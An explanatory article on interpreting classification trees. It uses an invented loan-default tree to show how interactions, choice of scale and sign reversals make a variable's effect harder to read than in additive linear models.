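# Why a variable's effect is hard to read from a classification tree when it depends on other variables

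## Classification trees, additive linear models and the effect of one variable

A classification tree predicts which class a case belongs to, such as whether a borrower will default, by sorting the case through a sequence of questions, each about a single variable. An additive linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results to make a prediction. Machine-learning researchers count both among the most interpretable models, but Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people understand them in quite different ways: they look at a linear model's formula, where each variable has its own term, but at how a tree's questions divide up the cases.

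In an additive linear model, the sign of a variable's coefficient gives the direction of its effect, and the coefficient's size gives the strength. A classification tree has no such coefficient. A variable may appear on several branches or on only one, and a change in it can change the prediction by different amounts depending on the other variables. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction.

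### An invented loan tree

The tree below is a made-up example that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. It uses three variables: income (low or high), debt (low or high) and job tenure (short or long time in the current job).

```
Is income high?
├── No:  Is debt high?
│        ├── No:   20% default
│        └── Yes:  60% default
└── Yes: Is job tenure long?
         ├── Yes:  7% default
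         └── No:   Is debt high?
                   ├── No:   25% default
                   └── Yes:  15% default
```

Each question is called a split because it divides the cases that reach it. Each end point is called a leaf and holds a prediction. The answers that lead from the top of the tree to a leaf form a path. In *Decision trees*, Molnar recommends turning a path into a sentence by joining its answers with "and". For example, if income is high and tenure is short and debt is low, the predicted chance of default is 25%. Every applicant ends in exactly one leaf.

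The percentage in a leaf is the share of past cases there that defaulted. If the lender wants a yes or no, the usual rule is to predict the more common class in the leaf. Under that rule, the prediction is default for cases in the 60% leaf and no default for cases in the other four, so the yes-or-no output loses much of the information in the percentages.

We assume that the three variables are independent, so an applicant's income doesn't help predict their debt or tenure, and that each variable's two values are equally common. Real applicants are not like this, but the assumption keeps us from confusing one variable's effect with that of a correlated variable. The eight possible kinds of applicant then each make up an eighth of the population.

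| Income | Debt | Job tenure | Predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Short | 20% |
| Low | Low | Long | 20% |
| Low | High | Short | 60% |
| Low | High | Long | 60% |
| High | Low | Short | 25% |
| High | Low | Long | 7% |
| High | High | Short | 15% |
| High | High | Long | 7% |

Five leaves cover eight combinations because some paths include fewer than three questions. The average prediction over the whole population is 26.75%.

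Most variables in practice are numbers, and a split compares the number with a threshold. One path can test the same variable twice. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. Its first split tests whether the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, and its second tests whether it is at most 1.75 cm wide.

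### How an algorithm grows a tree

An algorithm chooses the tree's questions from past cases whose outcomes are known. Molnar says the most popular such algorithm is probably CART (classification and regression trees). It tries every variable and every possible threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups.

"Best separates" needs a measure. A common one is Gini impurity, which describes how mixed the classes are within a group. If $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group, the impurity is

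$$H = \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k).$$

With two classes and a default rate of $p$, the Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$. It is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when the group is split evenly between the two outcomes. The algorithm scores a split by averaging the impurities of the two resulting groups, weighted by their number of cases, and a lower score is better. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is a common alternative that works in much the same way.

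Suppose a lender has a large file of past applicants whose default rates exactly match those in the loan tree. The overall default rate of 26.75% gives an impurity of 0.392. Splitting on income produces a low-income group with a default rate of 40% and a high-income group with a rate of 13.5%. Their impurities are 0.480 and 0.234, which average 0.357. Splitting first on debt would give an average impurity of 0.377, and on tenure 0.390, so the algorithm splits on income first.

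The algorithm then looks for the best split within each group separately. Among low-income applicants, splitting on debt lowers the impurity from 0.480 to 0.400, while splitting on tenure does not lower it at all. Among high-income applicants, splitting on tenure lowers the impurity from 0.234 to 0.225, while splitting on debt would lower it only to 0.232, so the algorithm chooses tenure. Among high-income applicants with short tenure, a split on debt then lowers the impurity from 0.320 to 0.315. No further split lowers the impurity, and the result is the loan tree. With real data, some split nearly always seems to help a little, so users set a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per leaf, or prune the tree afterwards.

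This is called greedy splitting, because the algorithm takes the largest immediate gain and never looks ahead. Algorithms work this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. EPFL's *Decision trees* describes the resulting first split as "the best single split, not necessarily the first split of the best tree". A greedy algorithm can therefore pass over variables that matter only in combination.

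### The tree as a formula

A tree can also take the form of an equation. Let $R_1, \dots, R_M$ be the regions that the leaves mark out, let $c_m$ be the prediction in leaf $m$, and let $I(x \in R_m)$ be an indicator, equal to 1 if case $x$ falls in region $R_m$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \, I(x \in R_m).$$

For the loan tree this becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) = {} & 0.20 \cdot I(\text{low income, low debt}) \\
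& + 0.60 \cdot I(\text{low income, high debt}) \\
& + 0.07 \cdot I(\text{high income, long tenure}) \\
& + 0.25 \cdot I(\text{high income, short tenure, low debt}) \\
& + 0.15 \cdot I(\text{high income, short tenure, high debt}).
\end{aligned}
$$

For any one applicant, only one indicator equals 1, so the sum is that leaf's value. A tree is therefore also a sum, but each term corresponds to a region rather than a variable. Debt appears in four of the five terms, all four of which also include a condition on income and two of which include one on tenure.

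### The linear model and its logistic form

A linear model has one term per variable:

$$f(x) = \beta + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n.$$

The intercept $\beta$ is the output when every variable is zero. Each coefficient $w_j$ is the change in output when $x_j$ rises by one unit and the other variables stay the same. Heiss (2022), in *Marginalia*, compares numerical variables to sliders and categorical variables to switches. In Heiss's model of penguins' body mass, each extra millimetre of flipper length adds about 50 grams, whatever the starting length. In a second model, switching the species from Adelie to Gentoo adds about 1,390 grams. The loan tree's three variables would all be switches in a linear model, with 0 for one value and 1 for the other.

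Linear models are the simplest additive models. An additive model is a sum of separate contributions, one per variable, and each contribution may follow a curve instead of a straight line. In any additive model, the contribution of one variable does not depend on the values of the others.

Probabilities cause a difficulty here, because they have to stay between 0 and 1 and a weighted sum can take any value. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, therefore applies the sum to the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* starts from a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for failure and so gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case about 1.39. A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, and smaller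 probabilities have negative log-odds. For the loan applicants the model would read

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debt} + w_3 \cdot \text{tenure},$$

where $p$ is the probability of default. To get back from log-odds $z$ to a probability, one computes $e^z/(1+e^z)$.

The model is additive in log-odds but not in probability. *Slopes*, a chapter of the online book for the marginaleffects statistics package, gives a simulated example in which the true model has an intercept of −1 and a coefficient of 0.5 on its only variable. Where that variable equals 0, the probability rises at a rate of about 9.8 percentage points per unit. The rate is 1.4 points at −5 and 0.9 at 10. The coefficient's sign still gives the direction everywhere, but the size of the change in probability depends on the starting point.

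### Conditional and average effects

Comparing trees with linear models takes a definition of "effect" that applies to both. A conditional effect is the change in a model's prediction when one variable changes and the others stay at stated values. Changing variable $j$ from $a$ to $b$ gives

$$f(b, x_{-j}) - f(a, x_{-j}),$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for the values of all the other variables. Take an applicant with high income and low debt. Moving from short to long tenure takes the loan tree's prediction from 25% to 7%, so the conditional effect of tenure for this applicant is −18 percentage points.

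For smooth models, many researchers instead use a derivative, the slope of the prediction at a single point. This is of little use with a tree because the prediction is flat inside every region, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and at a threshold the prediction jumps and has no slope. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for replacing derivatives with plain differences like the one above, and they count tree-based models among the cases where differences work better.

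An average effect is the mean of a variable's conditional effects over a stated population. For $n$ cases it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(b, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - f(a, x^{(i)}_{-j})\right].$$

In a linear model without interactions, every term in this sum is the same, so the average effect of a one-unit rise in the variable equals its coefficient. In other models the terms can differ, and the average then depends on who is in the population.

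Both definitions concern the model's output. If the loan tree's prediction falls when tenure goes from short to long, that does not mean staying in a job longer would make a particular borrower more likely to repay.

Many writers would call one or other of these quantities a "marginal effect", which is confusing because the term has two meanings. Economists and political scientists usually mean a derivative, the effect of a small increase in a variable, as in "marginal cost". Elsewhere the word comes from marginalising, or averaging over the other variables, and the machine-learning chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses it in this sense. The two meanings conflict because the slope at one point is conditional on the other variables, and averaging removes that conditioning. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and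 Python*, complain of "imprecise and inconsistent terminology across disciplines".

Even within the economists' usage, one model can yield several marginal effects. marginaleffects uses data from a study of whether people went to a centre to learn their HIV status, and looks at the effect of distance from the centre. For a person who had a cash incentive and lived one unit of distance away, the probability of going fell at a rate of 6.9 percentage points per further unit. The rate was 2.4 points for a person average in every respect, and the average rate over everyone in the data was 5.2 points.

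In clinical trials, a conditional effect is the effect within a subgroup of patients. Statisticians often call the effect on the whole population marginal, and regulators call it unconditional. The choice of scale also matters. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives a hypothetical example in which a new drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80% in patients with a certain biomarker and from 4% to 25% in patients without it. In both groups, the odds of success are 8 times as high with the drug as with a placebo. When the groups, which are equal in size, are pooled, the ratio drops to 4.8, even if the trial has no flaws. The difference in success rates is about 47 percentage points in one group and 21 in the other, and the pooled difference is their average, 34, which is a good reason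 to state average effects in percentage points.

### Two questions a reader may ask

A person looking at a model may want to know why it made a particular prediction, or what a variable does in general. Scholbeck and colleagues call explanations of the first kind local and those of the second kind global. If an applicant asks why the loan tree puts them at 25%, the natural reply is their path through the tree: high income, short tenure, low debt. A lender deciding whether to collect information on debt, or a regulator checking how the model treats people who owe a lot, needs a global explanation. Räz seeks this kind, an understanding of how the prediction function behaves as a whole, and points out that policymakers and the people a model is used to judge need it as much as the model's builders do.

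In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows a variable's effect in one case also knows its effect in all the others. Räz calls this local-to-global inference and denies that trees allow it, because one can't infer from how a tree's prediction behaves in one region how it behaves elsewhere.

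## What it means for one variable's effect to depend on another

Interactions are the reason that local-to-global inference fails in a tree. For two binary variables, A and B, four predictions settle whether they interact. Write $f(a,b)$ for the prediction when A has the value $a$ and B has the value $b$. The conditional effect of A is $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ when B is 0 and $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ when B is 1. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

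$$D = [f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)].$$

If $D$ is zero, the effects of A and B add up. Rearranging the four terms of $D$ gives $[f(1,1) - f(1,0)] - [f(0,1) - f(0,0)]$, which is the same formula with A and B swapped. So if A's effect depends on B, B's effect depends on A by the same amount.

The logical operations AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true) make simple examples.

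| Operation | $f(0,0)$ | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $f(1,1)$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that AND and OR can each be written as a multiple of XOR plus separate contributions from A and B, so the interaction is the same in both apart from its sign. The paper reserves the term "pure interaction" for variation in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can explain.

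### Continuous variables and higher orders

For continuous variables, the counterpart of $D$ is the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, which measures how the slope of $f$ in $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ rises. If $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 5x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $3 + 5x_2$ and the mixed derivative is 5. Without the last term, the mixed derivative would be zero. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, count two variables as interacting if the average of the squared mixed derivative is above zero. Squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out.

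When $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact, the function is a sum of two parts, one without $x_j$ and the other without $x_k$. When $x_j$ interacts with no variable at all, it gets a term to itself:

$$f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j}).$$

In *Function Trees*, Friedman (2024) calls such a function additive in $x_j$. A reader can study $f_j$ as a single curve and ignore the other variables. A model can be additive in some variables and not in others.

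A tree's slopes are zero almost everywhere, so we again use differences instead of derivatives. We pick two values for each variable and compute $D$.

Three variables interact jointly if the $D$ of two of them depends on the third. In the loan tree, $D$ for income and debt is −50 percentage points when tenure is short and −40 when it is long, so the three variables have a joint interaction of 10 points. In general, $n$ variables have an $n$-way interaction if their combined effect can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. Each leaf's term in a tree's formula involves only the variables on that leaf's path, so a tree that splits on at most three variables along any path has no interactions among more than three variables.

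It is less clear how much higher-order interactions matter in practice. Friedman warns that a model restricted to pairs can mislead, because a higher-order interaction makes the shape of a pair's joint effect depend on variables outside the pair. But *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) describes a method for breaking up sums of many trees, which adds a higher-order term only where lower-order terms are not enough. The result often consists mainly of terms for single variables and pairs.

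### Correlated variables and curved effects

Interaction is different from correlation, though people often confuse them. Two variables are correlated if certain values of one tend to occur with certain values of the other in the population, and they interact if the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with hospitals that try to assess the health of a fetus. A good ultrasound device helps only if the staff know how to use it, so devices and training interact. Training and clean floors are correlated, because hospitals with well-trained staff also tend to have clean floors, but they do not interact, because training helps just as much whether the floors are clean or dirty.

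If an analyst leaves training out of a regression, clean floors will seem to improve diagnosis, but the apparent effect disappears once the analyst adds training. The coefficient on clean floors changes entirely because clean floors and training are correlated, not because they interact. Variables can also interact without being correlated, as do the three in the loan tree, which are independent by assumption.

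But correlation can make an interaction hard to find. Few hospitals would buy an expensive device that nobody there can operate. If the data contain no such hospital, one of the four combinations is missing and we cannot estimate $D$.

A curved effect is also different from an interaction. With $f = x_1^2 + x_2$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 5. The effect depends on where $x_1$ starts but not on $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is zero. A tree represents such a curve as a staircase by splitting on the same variable several times. Repeated splits on petal width, as in scikit-learn's iris tree, therefore do not by themselves amount to an interaction.

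Friedman tests his method on a simulated function that includes both a curve in one variable, $7x_3^2$, and interactions between variables. The term $4\sin(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ is a two-way interaction, and $15(x_4+0.4)(x_5-0.6)(x_6+0.2)$ is a three-way interaction.

The variables in this simulation are independent, which keeps the terms distinct. Friedman and Popescu point out that when two inputs are highly correlated, a curved effect of one can look like an interaction between them. Suppose the outcome depends on $x_1^2$, and $x_2$ is nearly always close to $x_1$. Then $x_1x_2$ predicts the outcome almost as well as $x_1^2$, so a very accurate model may contain an interaction that is absent from the process that generated the data.

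### Changes in size and changes of sign

An interaction may change only the size of a variable's effect, or it may reverse the effect's direction, so that the variable raises the prediction in some cases and lowers it in others. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call the first kind quantitative and the second qualitative. Psychologists often call the second kind a crossover.

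Berrington de González and Cox take their example of a reversal from a British study of a form of hormone-replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, the risk of endometrial cancer was 1.54 times as high in users as in women who had never used the therapy. Among obese women, it was only 0.67 times as high. For women between these two weight groups, the ratio was 1.07, which is compatible with no effect. Berrington de González and Cox consider such reversals relatively rare but usually of considerable interest.

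Estimates on opposite sides of "no effect" are not enough to show that an effect reverses between groups. In another of their examples, men who drank at least six cups of coffee a week had about one-third as high a risk of Parkinson's disease as men who drank none. For women the ratio was 1.09, but the confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 1.93, so coffee could raise women's risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

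In the loan tree, high debt raises predicted default among low-income applicants but lowers it among high-income applicants with short tenure, so debt's effect on the prediction changes sign.

An interaction has the same size whichever variable one starts from, but one variable's effect can change sign while the other's does not. For example, let the predictions be $f(0,0) = 10\%$, $f(1,0) = 20\%$, $f(0,1) = 40\%$ and $f(1,1) = 30\%$. A raises the prediction by 10 points when B is 0 and lowers it by 10 when B is 1. B raises it by 30 points when A is 0 and by 10 when A is 1. The difference between the two effects, $D$, is −20 for both variables. If $m$ is the plain average of a variable's two effects, they equal $m - D/2$ and $m + D/2$, so they have opposite signs exactly when $|D|/2 > |m|$. Here $|D|/2$ is 10, and $m$ is 0 for A and 20 for B, so only A's effect reverses.

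### Whether two variables on one path interact

People often read interactions directly from a tree's paths. *Feature Interaction Constraints*, a page in the documentation of XGBoost, a popular library for building sums of trees, states, "Variables that appear together in a traversal path are interacting with one another". Its reason is that a lower question applies only to cases with a certain answer to the question above.

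Here is a tree for which that is false.

```
Is A = 1?
├── No:  Is B = 1?
│        ├── No:   10%
│        └── Yes:  20%
└── Yes: Is B = 1?
         ├── No:   30%
         └── Yes:  40%
```

Both variables appear on every path, but B adds 10 points in each branch. $D$ is therefore zero, and the tree reduces to the additive linear model $f = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B$.

A user raised this objection on XGBoost's forum, in a thread titled *Feature Intreaction*. The reply was that the documentation means an interaction in the predictive model, which need not exist in the data. That is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't rescue the claim, since the tree above is a predictive model and has no interaction. (The user's own counterexample, an OR gate, was a poor choice, because OR does have one.)

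Two variables can interact in a tree only if they share a path, as Friedman and Popescu explain for models made of rules taken from trees, but sharing a path does not guarantee an interaction. A shared path is necessary because of the tree's formula. If no path contains both A and B, every leaf's term leaves out at least one of them, so the tree is a sum of a part without A and a part without B. For example, if a tree splits on A only when income is low and on B only when income is high, A and B cannot interact with each other, although each may interact with income.

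To find out whether two variables that share a path interact, one has to compare branches. Suppose a tree splits on A, and B appears somewhere below that split. If B changes the prediction in one branch and is absent from the other, then it has an effect in only one of them, so $D$ cannot be zero and the two variables must interact. In the loan tree, job tenure and income interact in this way, because tenure affects predictions among high-income applicants and is never used for low-income ones.

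If B appears in both branches, we have to compare the predictions to tell whether its effect differs between them. Boulesteix and colleagues describe a tree for two variables that don't interact as having the same second variable, with the same effect, on both sides of the first split. If the second variable is numerical, the thresholds must also match. For example, if B is age and one branch splits at 30 and the other at 40, going from 25 to 35 changes the prediction only in the first branch.

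These comparisons have to use the leaves' values, with any other variables held constant. The drawing alone can be misleading, because trees that look quite different can make the same predictions. For example, the four-leaf tree above could split on B first and still predict the same values. In *Detecting interactions with random forests*, Strobl, Rothacher and colleagues (2024) therefore advise looking at the entire pattern of predictions in the end nodes to see whether variables interact.

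### The same predictions on two scales

Whether that pattern contains an interaction also depends on the units of the output. For example, a logistic regression might model the log-odds of default as $-3 + 2A + 2B$.

| A | B | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |

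A adds 2 to the log-odds whether B is 0 or 1, so $D$ is zero on the log-odds scale. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. On the probability scale, A adds 22 percentage points when B is 0 and 46 when B is 1, so $D$ is 24 points. As in any logistic regression, the same step in log-odds changes the probability more near 50% than near 0%.

If these four probabilities are the leaves of a tree, A's effect looks twice as large in one branch as in the other, even though the regression has no interaction. Both readings are right about the same four predictions. The reverse can also happen. In the tree with leaves of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, B always adds 10 points, so the effects are additive in probability. But B multiplies the odds by 2.25 when A is 0 and by only 1.56 when A is 1, so there is an interaction in log-odds.

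A change of scale can even reverse which group shows the larger effect. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that uses a mentoring programme to try to keep its employees. Mentoring cuts the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers, and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers relative to the starting probability (about 76% against 30%).

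| Measure of the reduction | Remote | On-site |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Percentage points | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Share of the original risk | 76% | 30% |

Mentoring works better for remote workers on the first and last measures and better for on-site workers on the second. Disciplines disagree about which measure to use. According to Rohrer and Arslan, psychologists tend to interpret the interaction in log-odds, while an editorial comment in a leading sociology journal advises authors against this, and economists also favour probabilities. Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale that fits the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points and mentor the on-site workers. Similarly, a lender who wants to know how many loans will go bad should compare probabilities.

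The same choice arises with real data. In a study that Berrington de González and Cox discuss, smokers had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people with neither exposure, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times the risk. If the extra risks simply added up, the last figure would be 30.9; if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. So asbestos and smoking reinforce each other slightly on the additive scale but interfere with each other a great deal on the multiplicative scale. The study was meant to inform policy on whether asbestos workers should get special help to stop smoking, and the additive scale is the relevant one for that question. The excess over 30.9 was not statistically significant, and Berrington de González and Cox conclude that the data suggest no special programme is needed.

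### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Psychologists have a particular reason to worry about scales, since they measure behaviour to learn about something they can't observe. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a memory experiment in which the chance of a correct answer falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Whether people also forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relationship. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it. If researchers know only that better memories produce more correct answers, they cannot tell from the experiment which condition has faster forgetting.

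No strictly increasing change of scale $g$ can remove a sign reversal. Such a change preserves the order of predictions, so if $f(1,b)$ is larger than $f(0,b)$, then $g(f(1,b))$ is larger than $g(f(0,b))$. If A raises the output when B is 0 and lowers it when B is 1, it also does so on the new scale. In an additive model, A has the same effect for both values of B, so no such change of scale can make the model additive. The same is true if A has an effect for one value of B and exactly none for the other, because equal predictions stay equal.

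For two binary variables the converse holds too. If neither variable's effect reverses or drops to zero, some increasing scale for the output removes the interaction. Suppose both variables always raise the output and A's effect is the smaller when each acts alone. If the four outputs are relabelled 0, 1, 2 and 3, from lowest to highest, A always adds 1 and B always adds 2. With more variables or more values, one scale has to remove the interaction from every comparison, and there may be no such scale. Even where one exists, Berrington de González and Cox caution against using it to remove an interaction if nobody can interpret it, as with the cube root of something that isn't a volume.

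The debt reversal in the loan tree therefore remains when effects are measured in log-odds, and a logistic regression cannot reproduce it without an extra term for the combination of variables.

Later work suggests that few psychologists took up Loftus's point. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four recognised an interaction that a change of scale could remove. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the issue. In a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each, and classed four as clear crossovers. Domingue et al. (2022) show that when a conventional regression model's assumptions do not suit the outcome's scale, the model can produce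 spurious interactions.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to average effects. A design with two binary factors yields an average effect for each factor and an interaction, and they argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. If the interaction is the smallest, neither factor's effect changes direction, and a change of scale can remove the interaction. If one factor's average effect is the smallest, that factor must raise the outcome at one level of the other factor and lower it at the other level, and stretching part of the scale can make the average effect positive or negative.

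Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" when one of the effects is exactly zero. They advise caution in experiments, because a non-significant result does not prove that an effect is zero. In a tree the zero is exact, because changing a variable's value cannot change the prediction in a branch that never splits on it. The interaction between income and tenure in the loan tree therefore remains under every strictly increasing change of scale. In the population, however, tenure might have a small effect among low-income applicants, even though the algorithm did not split on tenure there.

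All of this requires the change of scale to be strictly increasing. Rohrer and Arslan note that a scale giving every case the same value would remove all interactions, along with all effects. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions is a less extreme example, since it merges all probabilities on the same side of 50%. This can create an interaction. Leaves of 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% are additive, but their predictions are no, no, no and yes, which is the AND function. It can also hide a reversal. In the loan tree's yes-or-no output, debt changes the prediction from no default to default among low-income applicants but never changes it among high-income ones.

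## What tracing the branches tells a reader

A person can read a finished tree without knowing anything about the data or the algorithm behind it. Explaining one prediction this way takes little work, but finding out what a variable does takes much more because its effects may be spread over several branches.

### One prediction, one path

To explain a prediction, a reader needs only the path to its leaf. An applicant with high income, short tenure and low debt reaches the 25% leaf after three questions. Even a tree with 64 leaves takes only six questions per case if all its paths are equally long.

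The path lists the applicant's answers but does not show whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Many people would assume that high income and low debt helped this applicant. We can check this by changing one answer at a time and following the new path.

| Change to the applicant | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Low income instead of high | 20% |
| Long tenure instead of short | 7% |
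| High debt instead of low | 15% |

Every change lowers the prediction, so all three answers count against this applicant, including the high income and the low debt. A reader can't learn this from the path alone. The comparison for income even requires looking at a leaf on the other side of the tree.

### Every split on a variable

Finding a variable's effect is a longer procedure:

1. Find every split on the variable.
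2. Note the answers above each split, since they determine which cases reach it.
3. Fix the values of all the other variables, follow the tree once for each value of the variable of interest, and subtract one prediction from the other.
4. Repeat this for every combination of the other variables that could lead to different leaves.

The loan tree has two splits on debt. Low-income applicants reach the first, where high debt raises the prediction from 20% to 60%. That side of the tree has no split on tenure, so the effect is +40 percentage points whether tenure is short or long. Applicants with high income and short tenure reach the second split, where high debt lowers the prediction from 25% to 15%, an effect of −10 points. Applicants with high income and long tenure, who make up a quarter of the population, never reach a split on debt, so the effect for them is zero. This zero is easy to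 overlook because no split shows it.

The number of splits on a variable can differ from the number of effects it has. Tenure has only one split but two nonzero effects. Among high-income applicants, long tenure leads to the 7% leaf, while short tenure leads to a split on debt. Moving from short to long tenure therefore lowers the prediction by 18 percentage points if debt is low and by 8 if debt is high.

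### Why the first split is the hardest to read

The tree splits first on income, and the average prediction is 40% for low-income applicants and 13.5% for high-income applicants. Drawings of trees often print such averages beside the branches, but the 26.5-point difference between them does not apply to every applicant. An applicant with low debt and short tenure has a prediction of 20% with low income and 25% with high income, so high income raises the predicted risk by 5 points.

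| Variable changed | Other variables | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, low to high | Low income, either tenure | +40 |
| | High income, short tenure | −10 |
| | High income, long tenure | 0 |
| Tenure, short to long | Low income, either debt | 0 |
| | High income, low debt | −18 |
| | High income, high debt | −8 |
| Income, low to high | Low debt, short tenure | +5 |
| | Low debt, long tenure | −13 |
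| | High debt, short tenure | −45 |
| | High debt, long tenure | −53 |

The two averages mislead because neither is the prediction for any applicant. The 40% combines leaves of 20% and 60%, and the 13.5% combines leaves of 7%, 25% and 15%. If one applicant's income changes, the applicant moves from one leaf to another, and debt and tenure determine which two. Comparing the sibling branches does not hold debt and tenure constant.

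In our invented population, the two income groups have the same mix of debt and tenure, so the gap of 26.5 points equals the average of the four effects of income. With real data the mixes usually differ. Suppose that 80% of low-income applicants have high debt but only 20% of high-income applicants do, and that nothing else changes. The averages become 52% and 15%, a gap of 37 points. The prediction in each leaf stays the same, and so does every conditional effect. The extra 10.5 points arise because the low-income group now contains more people with high debt.

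To read the effect of income correctly, a reader has to compare pairs of leaves, one from the low-income side of the tree and one from the high-income side. A pair is valid if one applicant could reach both leaves by changing income alone. With two leaves on one side and three on the other, there are six possible pairs, but two are invalid because their leaves require different levels of debt. The other four give the four effects in the table.

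The work grows quickly in larger trees. Suppose a tree of yes-or-no questions has 32 leaves on each side of its first split. If both sides use the same five further variables, there are 32 valid pairs of leaves. If the two sides share no variables, all 1,024 pairs are valid. A split just above two leaves takes only one subtraction. The effect of the variable at the top, which people see first and which often seems the most important, therefore usually takes the most work to find.

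### Leaves that show only a class

All these calculations need the percentages in the leaves. If the leaves show only "default" or "no default", a reader can't see most of the effects, and the lender's cutoff determines which ones remain visible.

| Leaf | Predicted default | Default at a 50% cutoff? | Default at a 22% cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt | 20% | No | No |
| Low income, high debt | 60% | Yes | Yes |
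| High income, long tenure | 7% | No | No |
| High income, short tenure, low debt | 25% | No | Yes |
| High income, short tenure, high debt | 15% | No | No |

At the 50% cutoff, tenure has no effect on anyone's class. Income matters only when debt is high, and there is no sign that income ever raises the risk. The high-income side of the drawing has two splits, but all three of its leaves are labeled "no default". The algorithm made these splits because they reduced Gini impurity, which can happen even when both new groups have the same majority class. The drawing does not show whether such a split separates a 7% risk from a 25% risk or two groups with almost the same risk.

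A lender would presumably refuse an applicant well before the risk of default reached 50%. With a cutoff of 22%, the predictions show that the effects of debt and income both reverse. High debt changes the prediction from no default to default for low-income applicants, and from default to no default for high-income applicants with short tenure. The predictions still don't show tenure's effect of −8 points among high-income applicants with high debt, because 15% and 7% are both below the cutoff.

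### Putting a tree into words

In *On classification trees and random forests in corpus linguistics*, Gries (2020) disputes the reputation trees have for being easy to describe in plain language, using examples of trees from linguists' studies of word order.

The first tree predicts whether a speaker puts the main clause before or after the subordinate clause, as in "I was shocked when..." or "When..., I was shocked". It has three splits, on the type of subordinate clause, the difference in length between the clauses, and the conjunction. Gries condenses the tree into one sentence: the main clause comes first unless the difference in length is above −2.5 words and the conjunction is "after" or "when".

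This approach fails on a larger tree from an earlier study. To describe just one of its splits, one has to say that the recipient is an animate noun phrase of up to five words and that the patient (the thing given, for instance) is two or three words long and not concrete, and then repeat all of this for the other branch. Each further level of a tree can add another condition to every description of the cases below it.

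Numerical variables cause a different problem, because a tree can split the same variable at several points. A third tree, grown from 200 examples, predicts whether someone will say "bit off the bird's head" or "bit the bird's head off". It first splits on the length of the object, at 4.5 syllables. Further down, it splits the shorter objects at 1.5 syllables and the longer ones at 9.5. Gries points out that a regression would represent the effect with a single slope, which one could report as "the more x, the more/less y".

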